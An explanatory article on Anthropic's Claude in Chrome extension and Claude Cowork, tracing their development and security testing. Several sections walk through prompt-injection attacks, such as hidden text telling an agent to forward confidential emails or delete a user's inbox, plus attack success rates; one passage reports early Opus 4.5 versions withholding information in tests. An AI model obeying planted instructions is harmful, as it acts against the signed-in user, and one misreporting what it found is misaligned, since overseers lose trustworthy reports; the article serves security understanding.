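# Claude Cowork in the Chrome browser

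## What Claude Cowork and Claude in Chrome are

Claude Cowork is an agent for long office tasks, and Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages in Google's browser. Both are products of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models. On 12 August 2026, Anthropic turned the extension's side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, so a user can now begin a task beside a web page and continue it in Claude's desktop, web or mobile app. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Max and Team subscribers got the change that day, and Pro subscribers were to get it over the following weeks.

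Access to the two products differed by plan. Claude's free plan includes neither. The paid plans are Pro, Max and Ultra for individuals (at $20, $100 and $200 a month in late 2026), and Team and Enterprise for organisations. Anthropic used to sell two sizes of Max and renamed the larger one Ultra at the end of October, as EconoTimes reported in *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), so "Max" in an August document covers both the current Max and Ultra plans.

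### From chatbot to agent

In a chatbot, the model (the trained program that produces the text) replies to what the user types, and the user does whatever has to happen next. An agent does some of that work too. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from April 2026, defines an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use" to accomplish a task, rather than following a fixed script as an older kind of automation would. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, then repeats the process until it finishes or needs to ask the user something.

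Anthropic gives the example of someone asking Claude to submit receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and enters the expense in the company's system. Then the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. A script would stop there or send the same bill again. Claude might notice that it doesn't know the cap, ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and apply the policy to the remaining receipts.

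The model produces only text. It never runs anything itself, as Anthropic explains to developers in *How tool use works*. To let it do something like enter data in an expense system, the developer gives it a list of tools, with a description of each and of the inputs it takes. To use one, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the inputs. Ordinary software around the model carries out the operation and returns the result. The software then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added at the end, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool or hits some limit.

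A small task shows the rhythm of it. Suppose a user has a conference website open in one tab and a leave form in another, and asks Claude to copy the start date of the conference into the form. (The operations below follow Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, documentation for developers who build browser agents of their own. The extension may differ from it in detail.)

The model first requests the contents of the conference page, and the software returns the page's text, which includes "14 October 2026". The model then requests the form in the other tab. The software returns it as a list of parts with short reference labels, such as ref_7 for a text field named "First day of leave" and ref_9 for a "Submit" button. The model requests a click on ref_7, and the software clicks and confirms that it has done so. The model then has the software type the date and take a screenshot. If the field has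 turned red because the form requires the month first, the model has the software retype the date in that order. If a part of the page has no usable label, the model can give a position on the screen instead.

Entering one date in a form takes an agent half a dozen round trips, while a person can do it in five seconds. Each step also uses some of the subscription's usage allowance, so an agent is not worth using for a single date. It starts to make sense when there are forty forms to fill in, or when the user wants to do something else in the meantime.

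The division of labour between model and software matters for safety. The model only outputs requests, which the software carries out, so a check or a person can block a click before it happens. The division also has a drawback, which is that the text of the conference page has gone into the same conversation as the user's instructions.

### Cowork, the extension and the session

Claude Cowork began in January 2026 as a desktop program, and Anthropic has since moved its work to its own servers. It uses the technology behind Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to do office work that involves no programming. The user describes an outcome, such as an expense report from a folder of receipts or a summary of the themes in interview transcripts, and can then leave Claude to work. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude draws up a plan, splits a large job into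 parts and sometimes gives those parts to several sub-agents (further copies of Claude) that work at the same time. Any code it writes runs in an isolated environment, separate from the user's computer. The user can follow the steps and redirect Claude as it works, and the finished files appear in the session.

A session is one continuing piece of work with Claude, including its conversation, files and context. In Cowork, it belongs to the user's account rather than to a particular machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* gives the example of someone who starts a task in Chrome while looking at a dashboard, then opens the same session on the desktop to work with the resulting files. Engadget's *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar* mentions that tasks can also begin in a Claude app and continue in the browser. The Chrome panel can read the page the user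 is viewing by itself, but it can reach files on the user's computer only if the Claude desktop app is open there.

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic first released as an experiment in August 2025, comes from the Chrome Web Store, and whoever installs it has to grant it a set of permissions. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen of them with a reason for each. Some are trivial (one allows notification sounds). The weight rests on a few:

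- "scripting" lets Claude read the text of web pages.
- "debugger" gives it control of the browser, meaning that it can click buttons, type and take screenshots.
- "tabs" lets it open, close and switch between tabs.
- "nativeMessaging" connects the extension to other Anthropic programs on the same computer.

With those permissions, the extension can do much of what a person can do in a web page. Anthropic supports it only in Google Chrome on a computer, not on phones or in other browsers built on Chromium, Chrome's open-source base.

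The side panel is the strip beside the web page where the user writes to Claude and reads its replies. It stays in place as the user moves from site to site. Anthropic recommends it for work that arises while browsing, such as comparing several open tabs, copying details from a page into a document, or going through a procedure on a website step by step while the user watches. The user can let Claude work across several pages at once by dragging the tabs into a colour-coded group.

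Users can also bring their skills into the panel. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, such as laying out a monthly report the way a particular firm wants it. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and describes them in its *Release notes* (2026) as a way to teach Claude "repeatable workflows". Users can save a skill in the side panel and run it later from their phone. Plugins bundle skills with sub-agents and connectors. The limits of connectors are the main argument for putting an agent in a browser.

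### Why an agent needs a browser

A connector links Claude directly to an outside service. Anthropic gives calendars, documents and issue trackers as examples. Most connectors use an API, a set of commands that a service offers to other programs. For example, Claude can request Tuesday's appointments from a calendar and receive them as data, without loading a web page or looking for a button to click.

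Connectors are usually better where they exist, so Anthropic built Cowork so that Claude tries them first, uses the browser when it has to, and takes over the user's screen only as a last resort. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* gives speed and precision as the reasons for this order.

Somebody has to build each connector, and for a lot of software nobody will. Anthropic's August announcement named internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples, and the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, adds admin consoles and invoice systems. For example, a supplier might have a website where its customers' bookkeepers log in, pick a month and download an invoice as a PDF. The site may have no API, and with a few hundred customers the supplier has little reason to pay for one. An agent that can operate a web page can use the portal as it stands, without the supplier doing anything or even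 knowing about it.

This greatly extends Claude's reach, but it is somewhat less reliable, since a page designed for people can change its layout overnight, whereas companies tend to give warning before they change an API. The portal also still requires a login, which Claude in Chrome handles by working in the browser where the bookkeeper has already signed in. Anthropic presents this to programmers as a feature, and says Claude can use applications such as Google Docs, Gmail and Notion without a connector once the user has logged in.

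### Prompt injection and the user's logins

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. Anthropic gave an example in November 2025 in which a user asks Claude to go through recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but also contains white text on a white background, which Claude can read but the user can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the attack works, the user still gets the drafts and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

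The attack can work because the tool loop passes both the user's request and the email to the model as text, and nothing in the text marks one as a command and the other as material to read. The model has to infer the difference, and a skilful attacker will write the hidden passage to resemble something the user might have asked for. Anthropic trains its models to resist such passages and runs separate detectors alongside them, but says that even together these measures do not guarantee protection.

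According to Anthropic, browsers make prompt injection worse because hostile text can appear almost anywhere, including in web pages, advertisements and embedded documents, and because an agent that follows it can take many actions, from filling in forms to downloading files. A chatbot without tools that followed the same text could at worst give its user a misleading answer.

When a person signs in to a website, the site normally stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends this cookie with each later request to show who is making it. Claude's clicks in that browser send the same cookie, so the website treats them as the account owner's. An attacker who steers Claude therefore doesn't need to steal a password or a one-time code, because the user has already entered both. The potential damage depends on what the user can access, and is much greater in a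 browser signed in to the company's email, its payroll system and a bank than in one signed in only to a newspaper subscription.

Connectors share part of this problem. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, they act with the user's permissions in the service, so Claude normally cannot open a file that the user could not open. But a connector offers a fixed list of operations, and the user can block individual ones, for example by letting Claude read mail but not send it. A web page where the user is signed in has no such list and includes every button available to the user, including those for exporting data and changing settings.

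In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic advises users to start with trusted sites and consider a separate browser profile for Claude with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, or work accounts with sensitive company data. The warning about work accounts is hard to reconcile with the sales pitch, because an internal dashboard or invoice system is almost by definition a work account with company data in it. Anthropic leaves users and their employers to judge when that data is sensitive.

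Under the same guidance, users are responsible for all browser actions Claude performs on their behalf, including messages, purchases and changes to data. Anthropic does not specify in the guidance whether this includes actions prompted by white text hidden on a web page.

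## August to December 2025: the extension's pilot and its first attack tests

Anthropic released the extension on 26 August 2025 as Claude for Chrome, and gave it to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan. Other users could join a waitlist. Anthropic's staff had already used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies and file routine expense reports, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users* (2025). eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) describes public demonstrations in which Claude found homes on the property site Zillow, summarised the comments on a Google document and put items in a cart on the delivery service DoorDash.

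Anthropic kept the pilot small for security reasons. Before the launch, it had tested attacks on the extension and found that hidden instructions could make Claude do real damage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) quotes the company as wanting to get the success rates of such attacks "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Anthropic also needed data from real use, because its testers could invent hostile web pages but couldn't reproduce the range of things people ask for, the sites they visit and the forms malicious content takes there. It planned to use the pilot to refine its detectors and permission settings, and to teach later models about attacks that its own tests had missed.

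The first users were paying subscribers who also served as test subjects, and Anthropic was open about this. Its advice on which sites to avoid was much the same as it is now. Anthropic ran the pilot because it regarded browser-using AI as "inevitable", given how much work happens in browsers. Perplexity, Google and Microsoft were already adding AI assistants to their browsers.

### What Claude sees and how it acts

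In *Claude in Chrome: A Threat Analysis*, the security company Zenity extracted the extension's list of tools from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The read_page tool returns a page's structure as a list of labelled parts, as in the leave form example. The get_page_text tool returns only the words, which suits long articles. Claude can also take a screenshot, which helps when the meaning depends on the layout or a picture.

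An attacker can exploit differences between a page's screenshot, text and structure. White text on a white background is invisible in a screenshot but present in the page's text. A form field hidden from visitors may still appear in the page's structure. An instruction in an image appears in the screenshot but not in the text. Someone who watches the page the whole time therefore doesn't see everything that Claude reads.

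Screenshots also pose a privacy risk. Anthropic warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation, and that Claude captures the active tab when the user opens the side panel. Someone who asks for help with one column of a staff spreadsheet may also share the salaries in the next column. The coloured tab group at least shows which tabs Claude is using.

Inside the extension, a background program tracks the task, while small scripts placed in the web pages read their contents and carry out actions. The extension sends the contents to Anthropic's servers and receives the model's next instruction.

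Most of the fifteen permissions in Anthropic's current list have limited uses. "alarms" starts scheduled tasks on time, and "system.display" provides the screen size so that clicks land in the right place. "downloads" lets Claude save and open files. "webNavigation" lets the extension intervene when the user is on a high-risk site.

The more powerful "debugger" permission gives an extension access to the functions behind Chrome's developer tools, which let web developers inspect a page and alter it while it runs. Other programs can reach these functions through a set of commands called the remote debugging protocol, and Google's extension documentation, *chrome.debugger*, describes the permission as another route to that protocol. An extension attaches itself to one or more tabs, sends commands and receives reports of what happens there. It can watch the traffic between the page and its server,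 follow the page's code as it runs, and change the page's content and styling.

Google groups the commands into domains. For security reasons, it lets extensions use only 27 of these domains, including Input (mouse and keyboard), Network, Storage and Runtime (running code in the page). Claude's control of the browser depends on this permission, so it matters more for safety than any of the others.

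Zenity found that, besides clicking and typing, Claude can read the messages a page writes to the browser's console (a log for developers), list the network requests a tab has made, and run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside the open page. The list of requests leaves out their headers and contents, but Zenity warns that it can still expose login tokens and session identifiers. These tools are useful to a programmer who wants Claude to find out why a page is broken, but Claude also has them when it works for people who have little use for them, such as a bookkeeper who wants an invoice downloaded. The tools also made the flaws that researchers found in the extension's own code in 2026 more dangerous.

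### The August attack tests

Anthropic tested the pilot version with 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. It ran them in what it called autonomous mode, where Claude acts without human intervention. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Every test case was a deliberate attack, so this figure is much higher than the risk in ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack.

In one test, Claude was processing a user's inbox when it read an email saying that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. It treated this as an instruction and deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Anyone who knows a victim's address can send such an email, with no stolen password and hardly any technical skill.

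With safeguards, the attack success rate in autonomous mode fell to 11.2%. Anthropic called that a meaningful improvement over its "computer use" feature, an earlier, more general way for Claude to operate a computer.

SiliconANGLE and eWeek both focus on safeguards that users could see. Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website, and Claude was to ask before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material. But the attack success rate was measured in a mode that doesn't wait for the user's approval, so confirmation requests can't have done much to lower it. Other defences, such as Anthropic's classifiers for detecting injections, presumably account for much of the drop.

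Anthropic advised against autonomous mode, and by default the extension asked users for more approvals than in that mode. This gave them another chance to stop a bad action, but the published rates don't measure how often they would have done so. SiliconANGLE had doubts, citing automation bias, the tendency to dismiss confirmation prompts when there are too many.

Anthropic separately tested attacks that exist only in browsers. PPC Land mentions hidden form fields and malicious text in web addresses, which an agent may read but a person would never notice. New safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. That is a good result against these particular attacks, but the set may have been small (five successes in fourteen attempts would give 35.7%), and one attack in nine still succeeded in the broader test with safeguards on.

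Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before it could make the extension generally available, and that internal testing couldn't replicate the real web.

### Willison's objection

The day before the pilot began, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to the whole idea of browser agents. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) discussed Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had shown that malicious instructions in a Reddit post could take control of Comet when a user merely asked it to summarise the thread. The instructions could make Comet find the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery and get the resulting code from the user's open Gmail. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave later reported that the vulnerability remained.

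Brave suggested that a browser should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when it passes them to the model. Willison objected that the model would still receive both as one stream of text, and that in nearly three years of trying nobody had demonstrated a convincing way for it to tell them apart. He therefore strongly expected that the concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

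In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for spending most of its announcement on the risks and called its approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but he still thought it was doomed. He called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and couldn't see how releasing such a tool could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The permission settings didn't reassure him either, because he didn't think it was reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

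Anthropic and Willison disagree partly about what to compare an agent with. Anthropic likened prompt injection to phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people. People keep using email even though phishing sometimes works, and on that view an agent that resists most attacks may be worth having. Willison applies the standard of computer security, where the attacker picks the weakest point and can keep trying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 supports him on one point. It states that a single malicious text on a public page can potentially compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a victim. If enough agents read the page, even an attack that rarely works can harm some users.

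Willison's objection also allows other designs, and his favourite was CaMeL, a 2025 research proposal. One model writes a small program from the user's request alone, before seeing any untrusted content, and ordinary software then enforces rules about where data may go. A general browser agent would be hard to run this way because it often can't choose its next click until it has seen the page.

### From 1,000 users to every Max subscriber

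Anthropic still expanded the pilot quickly. It admitted 10,000 Max users on 16 September, three weeks after the launch, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Claude could now continue a long task while the user looked at another tab, and users could save a prompt and reuse it with a slash command.

On 29 September Anthropic gave access to the remaining Max users on the waitlist. It also made a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default and let Claude work across several tabs at once. Claude could now navigate Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub from short instructions such as "schedule a meeting". Users got notifications when Claude had finished or needed their permission. In mid-October Anthropic switched the default to Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, and let Claude upload images, such as a receipt for an expense report.

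The extension moved from research preview to beta on 24 November, and every Max subscriber could install it. Users could now schedule recurring tasks. They could also approve a plan once and have Claude carry it out within the plan's limits without asking again.

Many of these additions let users leave Claude unsupervised for longer. A user who schedules a task for 6 a.m. won't be there to notice if Claude starts deleting emails. The more people used the extension this way, the more their safety depended on Claude's resistance to attack and on the automatic safeguards around it.

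### The November tests

Anthropic published new results for both when it released Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, and opened the beta. It said the improvements had informed its decision to open the beta. According to the system card, Anthropic built a number of web environments and inserted hostile text into pages that Claude would later see in a screenshot or read as text. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment to get an injection to work. The attacker, which Anthropic calls "Best-of-N", tries and combines many techniques known to be effective, and adapts as it goes. This makes it a harder test than a fixed list of cases, which a model may handle well while remaining vulnerable to new attacks.

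The table gives the attack success rate for four models. Each rate counts only the attacks that the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the trap.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards of August 2025 | Safeguards of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
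| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the new safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so that is about 30 to 45 successful attacks. The safeguards made more difference than the model. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four, did much better with the November safeguards than Opus 4.5 did without any. The August safeguards look weak by comparison, since they lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 by less than half a percentage point.

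The fairer comparison is along a row of the table, where the attacker stays the same. For Sonnet 4, the figure fell from 10.7% to 2.0%, a large improvement in three months. Setting this 1.4% beside August's 11.2% would suggest an eightfold improvement, but those two numbers come from different attacks.

Anthropic attributed part of the progress to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. It exposed Claude to injections embedded in simulated web content and rewarded it for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounded authoritative or urgent. Anthropic also improved the classifiers that scan untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and changed how Claude responds when they flag something. This release also introduced the probes that still screen web pages for Claude.

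The work against injections seems to have led earlier versions of Opus 4.5 to withhold some information from users. In simulated tests, Anthropic twice caught the model lying by omission. Once it misreported search results that were critical of Anthropic's safety work. The other time it didn't mention a note, supposedly from a previous copy of itself, about how to smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both the search results and the note were fictional. Anthropic thinks the measures against prompt injection best explain these cases, and found no sign of a broader tendency to mislead. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to distrust what it finds may also fail to report it. The user may well want to know that a page contained something strange.

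Some features of the test probably made the browser results look worse than they were. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but rarely missed a successful one. Anthropic later explained in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) that it had also run the test without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before acting. In a related test, where Claude operated a whole computer, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every attack.

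Other features of the test suggest the opposite. The attacker was a program, and Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outdo automated systems at finding creative attacks. The rate is also per attack, whereas a real attacker can try again. In the computer-use test, with safeguards but without extended thinking, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.32% of the time, but an attacker with 200 attempts to refine the attack succeeded 14.3% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0032)^200, or about 47%. It was lower presumably because some test set-ups were easy to break and others never failed. For the browser, Anthropic published only the rate per attack, so outsiders can't tell in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once in its 100 attempts.

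Willison raised the same problem that day, using another set of results. Gray Swan, an outside firm that tests AI systems, had measured how well models resist attacks during general tool use. It selected attacks from a public competition that had worked against several models, so these were hard cases. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, at 92.0% and 87.8% after a hundred. Willison accepted that this was a clear improvement, but he still didn't think that training models to resist injections was the right approach. He argued that developers should design their applications on the assumption that a sufficiently motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

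Anthropic's own assessment was close to his. It wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection." In August 2026 Anthropic retired the test behind these figures because its newer models had stopped failing it. The harder attacks that replaced it succeeded against Opus 4.5 far more often than the earlier 1.4%.

### December: all paid plans

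Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk low enough to open the beta on 18 December 2025 to all paying subscribers, including those on the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* (2025) highlighted two new features. Users could record themselves doing a task and have Claude learn to repeat it. Programmers could also link the extension to Claude Code and have Claude write a web page, open it in Chrome, read the error messages and correct the code.

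Administrators could switch the extension off for their whole organisation, or list the sites Claude was or wasn't allowed to visit. Users could start a task in Claude's desktop app and have Claude do the browser part in Chrome. Anthropic launched Cowork in the same app a month later.

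## January to July 2026: Cowork moves from the desktop to the user's account

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers with a Mac. The idea came from watching how people used Claude Code. In a March interview with Latent Space, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, the engineer Felix Rieseberg recalls that more and more people had been using it to manage expenses or organise notes the previous December. But Claude Code ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, which put many other people off. Cowork gave them the same agent with an ordinary message box.

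Anthropic built the first version in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). But Rieseberg says the team selected pieces from prototypes going back at least a year and a half.

On launch day, Willison (2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*) gave Cowork a folder of blog drafts and asked which unpublished ones were closest to ready. Claude found 46 drafts from the past three months, ran 44 searches of Willison's website to see which had already appeared there, and recommended three. Willison was pleased with the answer, although one of the three was a set of instructions that had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for the blog. As far as Willison could tell, Cowork was Claude Code with a friendlier interface and safer default settings.

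### A folder and a virtual machine

Claude could read, edit and create files only in a folder the user chose. It also worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolated from the user's real computer. Willison had Claude Code reverse-engineer the Mac app and found that the app used Apple's virtualisation software to start a small Linux system.

Rieseberg gives safety as one reason for the virtual machine. The other is that Claude often needs to install software to finish a job, and on the user's own system it would have to keep asking for permission. Rieseberg doesn't think a lawyer can sensibly answer a question about installing Homebrew, a programmer's tool for installing software on a Mac. Inside the virtual machine, Claude can install any software without asking, while separate controls limit what it can reach over the network.

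The virtual machine did not protect the files in the chosen folder. Anthropic warned in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that Claude could delete local files if told to and might misread instructions. Within two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had added deletion protection after a user accidentally removed files. Claude now needs explicit permission before it deletes anything permanently.

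From the first day, users could pair Cowork with Claude in Chrome for the parts of a task that needed a website. Chrome also runs outside the virtual machine, directly on the user's computer. The virtual machine can keep a malicious script away from the user's disk, but it can't stop Claude from pressing "Send" in an email account where the user is already signed in.

Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. When Claude fetched a web page without using the browser, it worked from a summary, partly to reduce the chance that hidden instructions would reach it. Claude in Chrome, by contrast, can read the page itself.

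In March, Rieseberg described all of Claude Code running inside the virtual machine. By June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the company had moved the agent's main loop onto the user's computer, and only shell commands and the code Claude wrote ran in the virtual machine. Claude could then keep working with files even if the virtual machine failed to start. But permission rules in the app now kept Claude's file tools inside the chosen folder. These rules are probably a weaker barrier than a separate operating system, because a bug in the app could undo them.

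### From preview to general release

Pro subscribers got Cowork on 16 January, and Team and Enterprise customers got it a week later. Cowork came to Windows on 10 February with the same features as on the Mac. On 9 April, Anthropic made Cowork generally available on all paid plans.

In between, it added several functions that later mattered in the browser, starting with plugins on 30 January. Companies can tailor plugins to a particular role by describing the changes in plain language. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reports that Anthropic published eleven starter plugins as open source, including one that researches sales prospects and one that checks legal documents for compliance risks.

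Cowork added scheduled tasks on 25 February. The Chrome extension had offered them for browser work since November, and Cowork extended them to files and connectors. A task could run on time only if the computer was awake.

Two additions in March made this dependence more awkward. Dispatch, released on 17 March, gave Pro and Max users one continuing conversation with Claude across phone and desktop. Someone on a train could ask for a report, and Claude would produce it on their computer at home. Six days later, Anthropic gave the same subscribers a preview of computer use, in which Claude looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. This let Claude use programs that had no connector or web page, although Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) warned that complex tasks sometimes needed a second try. Claude had to ask before opening each new application, and some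 were off limits by default.

By the spring, a user could direct Claude from anywhere, as long as their computer stayed on with the desktop app running. Mike Krieger, who had led product development at Anthropic, was a heavy user of Dispatch. He told the journalist Alex Heath in May that the "next logical thing" would be not having to leave the computer on all the time.

### 7 July: sessions move to Anthropic's servers

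On 7 July, Anthropic released Cowork on the web and on phones, and began running sessions on its own servers and saving them to the user's account. In *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*, Heath (2026) considered the move to the servers the real advance. The change began as a beta for Max users, with other subscription plans to follow. According to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*, sessions ran in the cloud by default, but users could still run them locally.

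Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes how a cloud session works. When the user starts a task, Anthropic creates a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for that session alone, and destroys it when the session ends. The agent's loop and any code Claude writes both run there. All outgoing traffic passes through a checkpoint that the sandbox can't alter, and can reach only approved destinations. The sandbox never holds the credentials for the user's connectors, because other Anthropic servers make the calls to them. Malicious code in the sandbox would therefore not find long-lived credentials for the user's mailbox, though it might find tokens that expire within hours.

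The main difference for the user is that work continues with the laptop closed. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of preparing for a Monday morning meeting. At 6 a.m. Claude reads the client's email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes a briefing and leaves a follow-up email as a draft. If it needs a decision, it sends the question to the user's phone. The announcement also promised that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it", but Cowork now has a setting that lets Claude work without stopping for approval.

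A session can't move between the cloud and the user's computer once it has started. In a cloud session, Anthropic saves the files Claude delivers to the user but not its other working files. According to Heath, conversations did not yet fully sync between desktop and phone in July.

Some functions still needed the desktop app, open and connected, even when the session itself ran in the cloud. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* names four:

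- reading and writing files in folders on the user's computer
- connectors that run on that computer
- operating the browser through Claude in Chrome
- computer use

To read a local file, the cloud session sends a request to the desktop app. The app checks that the file is in a connected folder and that the user's permissions allow the step, and then a copy of that one file goes to Anthropic's servers. If the app is closed, the session keeps running but can't reach the computer. The browser had the same limitation because the user's logins were in Chrome on the laptop. A scheduled task could prepare Monday's briefing overnight, but if it needed Chrome to get an invoice from a supplier's portal, that part had to wait until somebody opened the laptop.

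The move also sent more of the user's data to Anthropic. Local sessions already had to send whatever text Claude read, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Cloud sessions also keep the working copies of files and run the code that processes them on those servers. In March, Rieseberg had still argued that Silicon Valley undervalued the local computer. On 6 October, Anthropic removed the option to run new Cowork tasks locally on its individual plans, and it now directs people who want that to Claude Code. Existing desktop deployments at companies can still use local sessions.

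Sharing a session with Chrome depended on Cowork's move to the user's account in July. In January, the Cowork window displayed a notice that tasks "run locally and aren't synced across devices", so each session existed on only one machine. The Chrome extension's side panel kept its conversations separate, as Anthropic noted in August. The panel couldn't run Cowork by itself because an extension can't start the kind of virtual machine that Cowork used.

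Anthropic could have connected the panel to the desktop app, as it had done for phones with Dispatch, but some employees aren't allowed to install that app, and closing the laptop would still have stopped the work. Once the session was on Anthropic's servers, the panel could give users access to it too, and Anthropic added that access five weeks later.

### What people use Cowork for

Anthropic published figures on Cowork's use on the day it introduced cloud sessions. For *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), it took 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted them into 20 categories of work. No human analyst read individual sessions, and the researchers saw only the totals for each category. The eight largest were:

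| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software systems) | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

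The first two categories make up 49.8% of the sample. The first includes combining scattered updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets, and the second includes drafts, slide decks and proposals. Anthropic also announced that more than 90% of use "wasn't software development", which is correct by its own categories. But DevOps is also technical work, and including it brings the technical share to nearly 16%.

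The figures are good evidence that Cowork had users well beyond programming, since even a fairly inaccurate classifier would be unlikely to mistake most of a million coding sessions for office work. The exact shares are less certain, and Anthropic acknowledges several of the reasons. It had no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources, so much of that work was counted as business operations, which is probably part of why that category is so large. The shares also shifted around 11 May, apparently because Anthropic had changed its labelling system, so it used only the weeks after the change.

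Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour instead of taking a fixed percentage. This gives quiet hours too much weight and busy ones too little, so the sample can't show how much people use Cowork or how fast that use is growing. The cap may also understate office work, since personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in Anthropic's wider Economic Index (2026).

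Anthropic's interpretation of the figures goes further than the data support. It calls the two largest categories "the work around the work", meaning tasks that belong to many jobs but are rarely a person's core responsibility. It had said much the same in April, in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. But the classifier labelled the task, not the user's job. Reconciling a spreadsheet is a side task for a lawyer but core work for a bookkeeper, so the data don't show how often Cowork was doing the main part of someone's job.

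The figures also don't show whether Claude did the work well, whether anyone used the result, or whether using Claude saved time once checking is counted. They don't show how often Claude used a browser either, because the categories describe the kind of work and not the tools. In May, Cowork still ran on the user's own computer, so the sample doesn't cover sessions that continue overnight on a server.

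Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because Anthropic holds the data. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI companies often publish analyses of their own questions rather than those of independent researchers. In a pilot programme, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage with its privacy-preserving analysis tool.

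## 12 August 2026: the Chrome side panel becomes a Cowork session

Until 12 August, conversations in Chrome's side panel were available only there. Users couldn't open them in the desktop app, and new conversations in the app started without any of their content. That changed when Anthropic made each panel conversation a Cowork session of the kind it had been running on its own servers since July.

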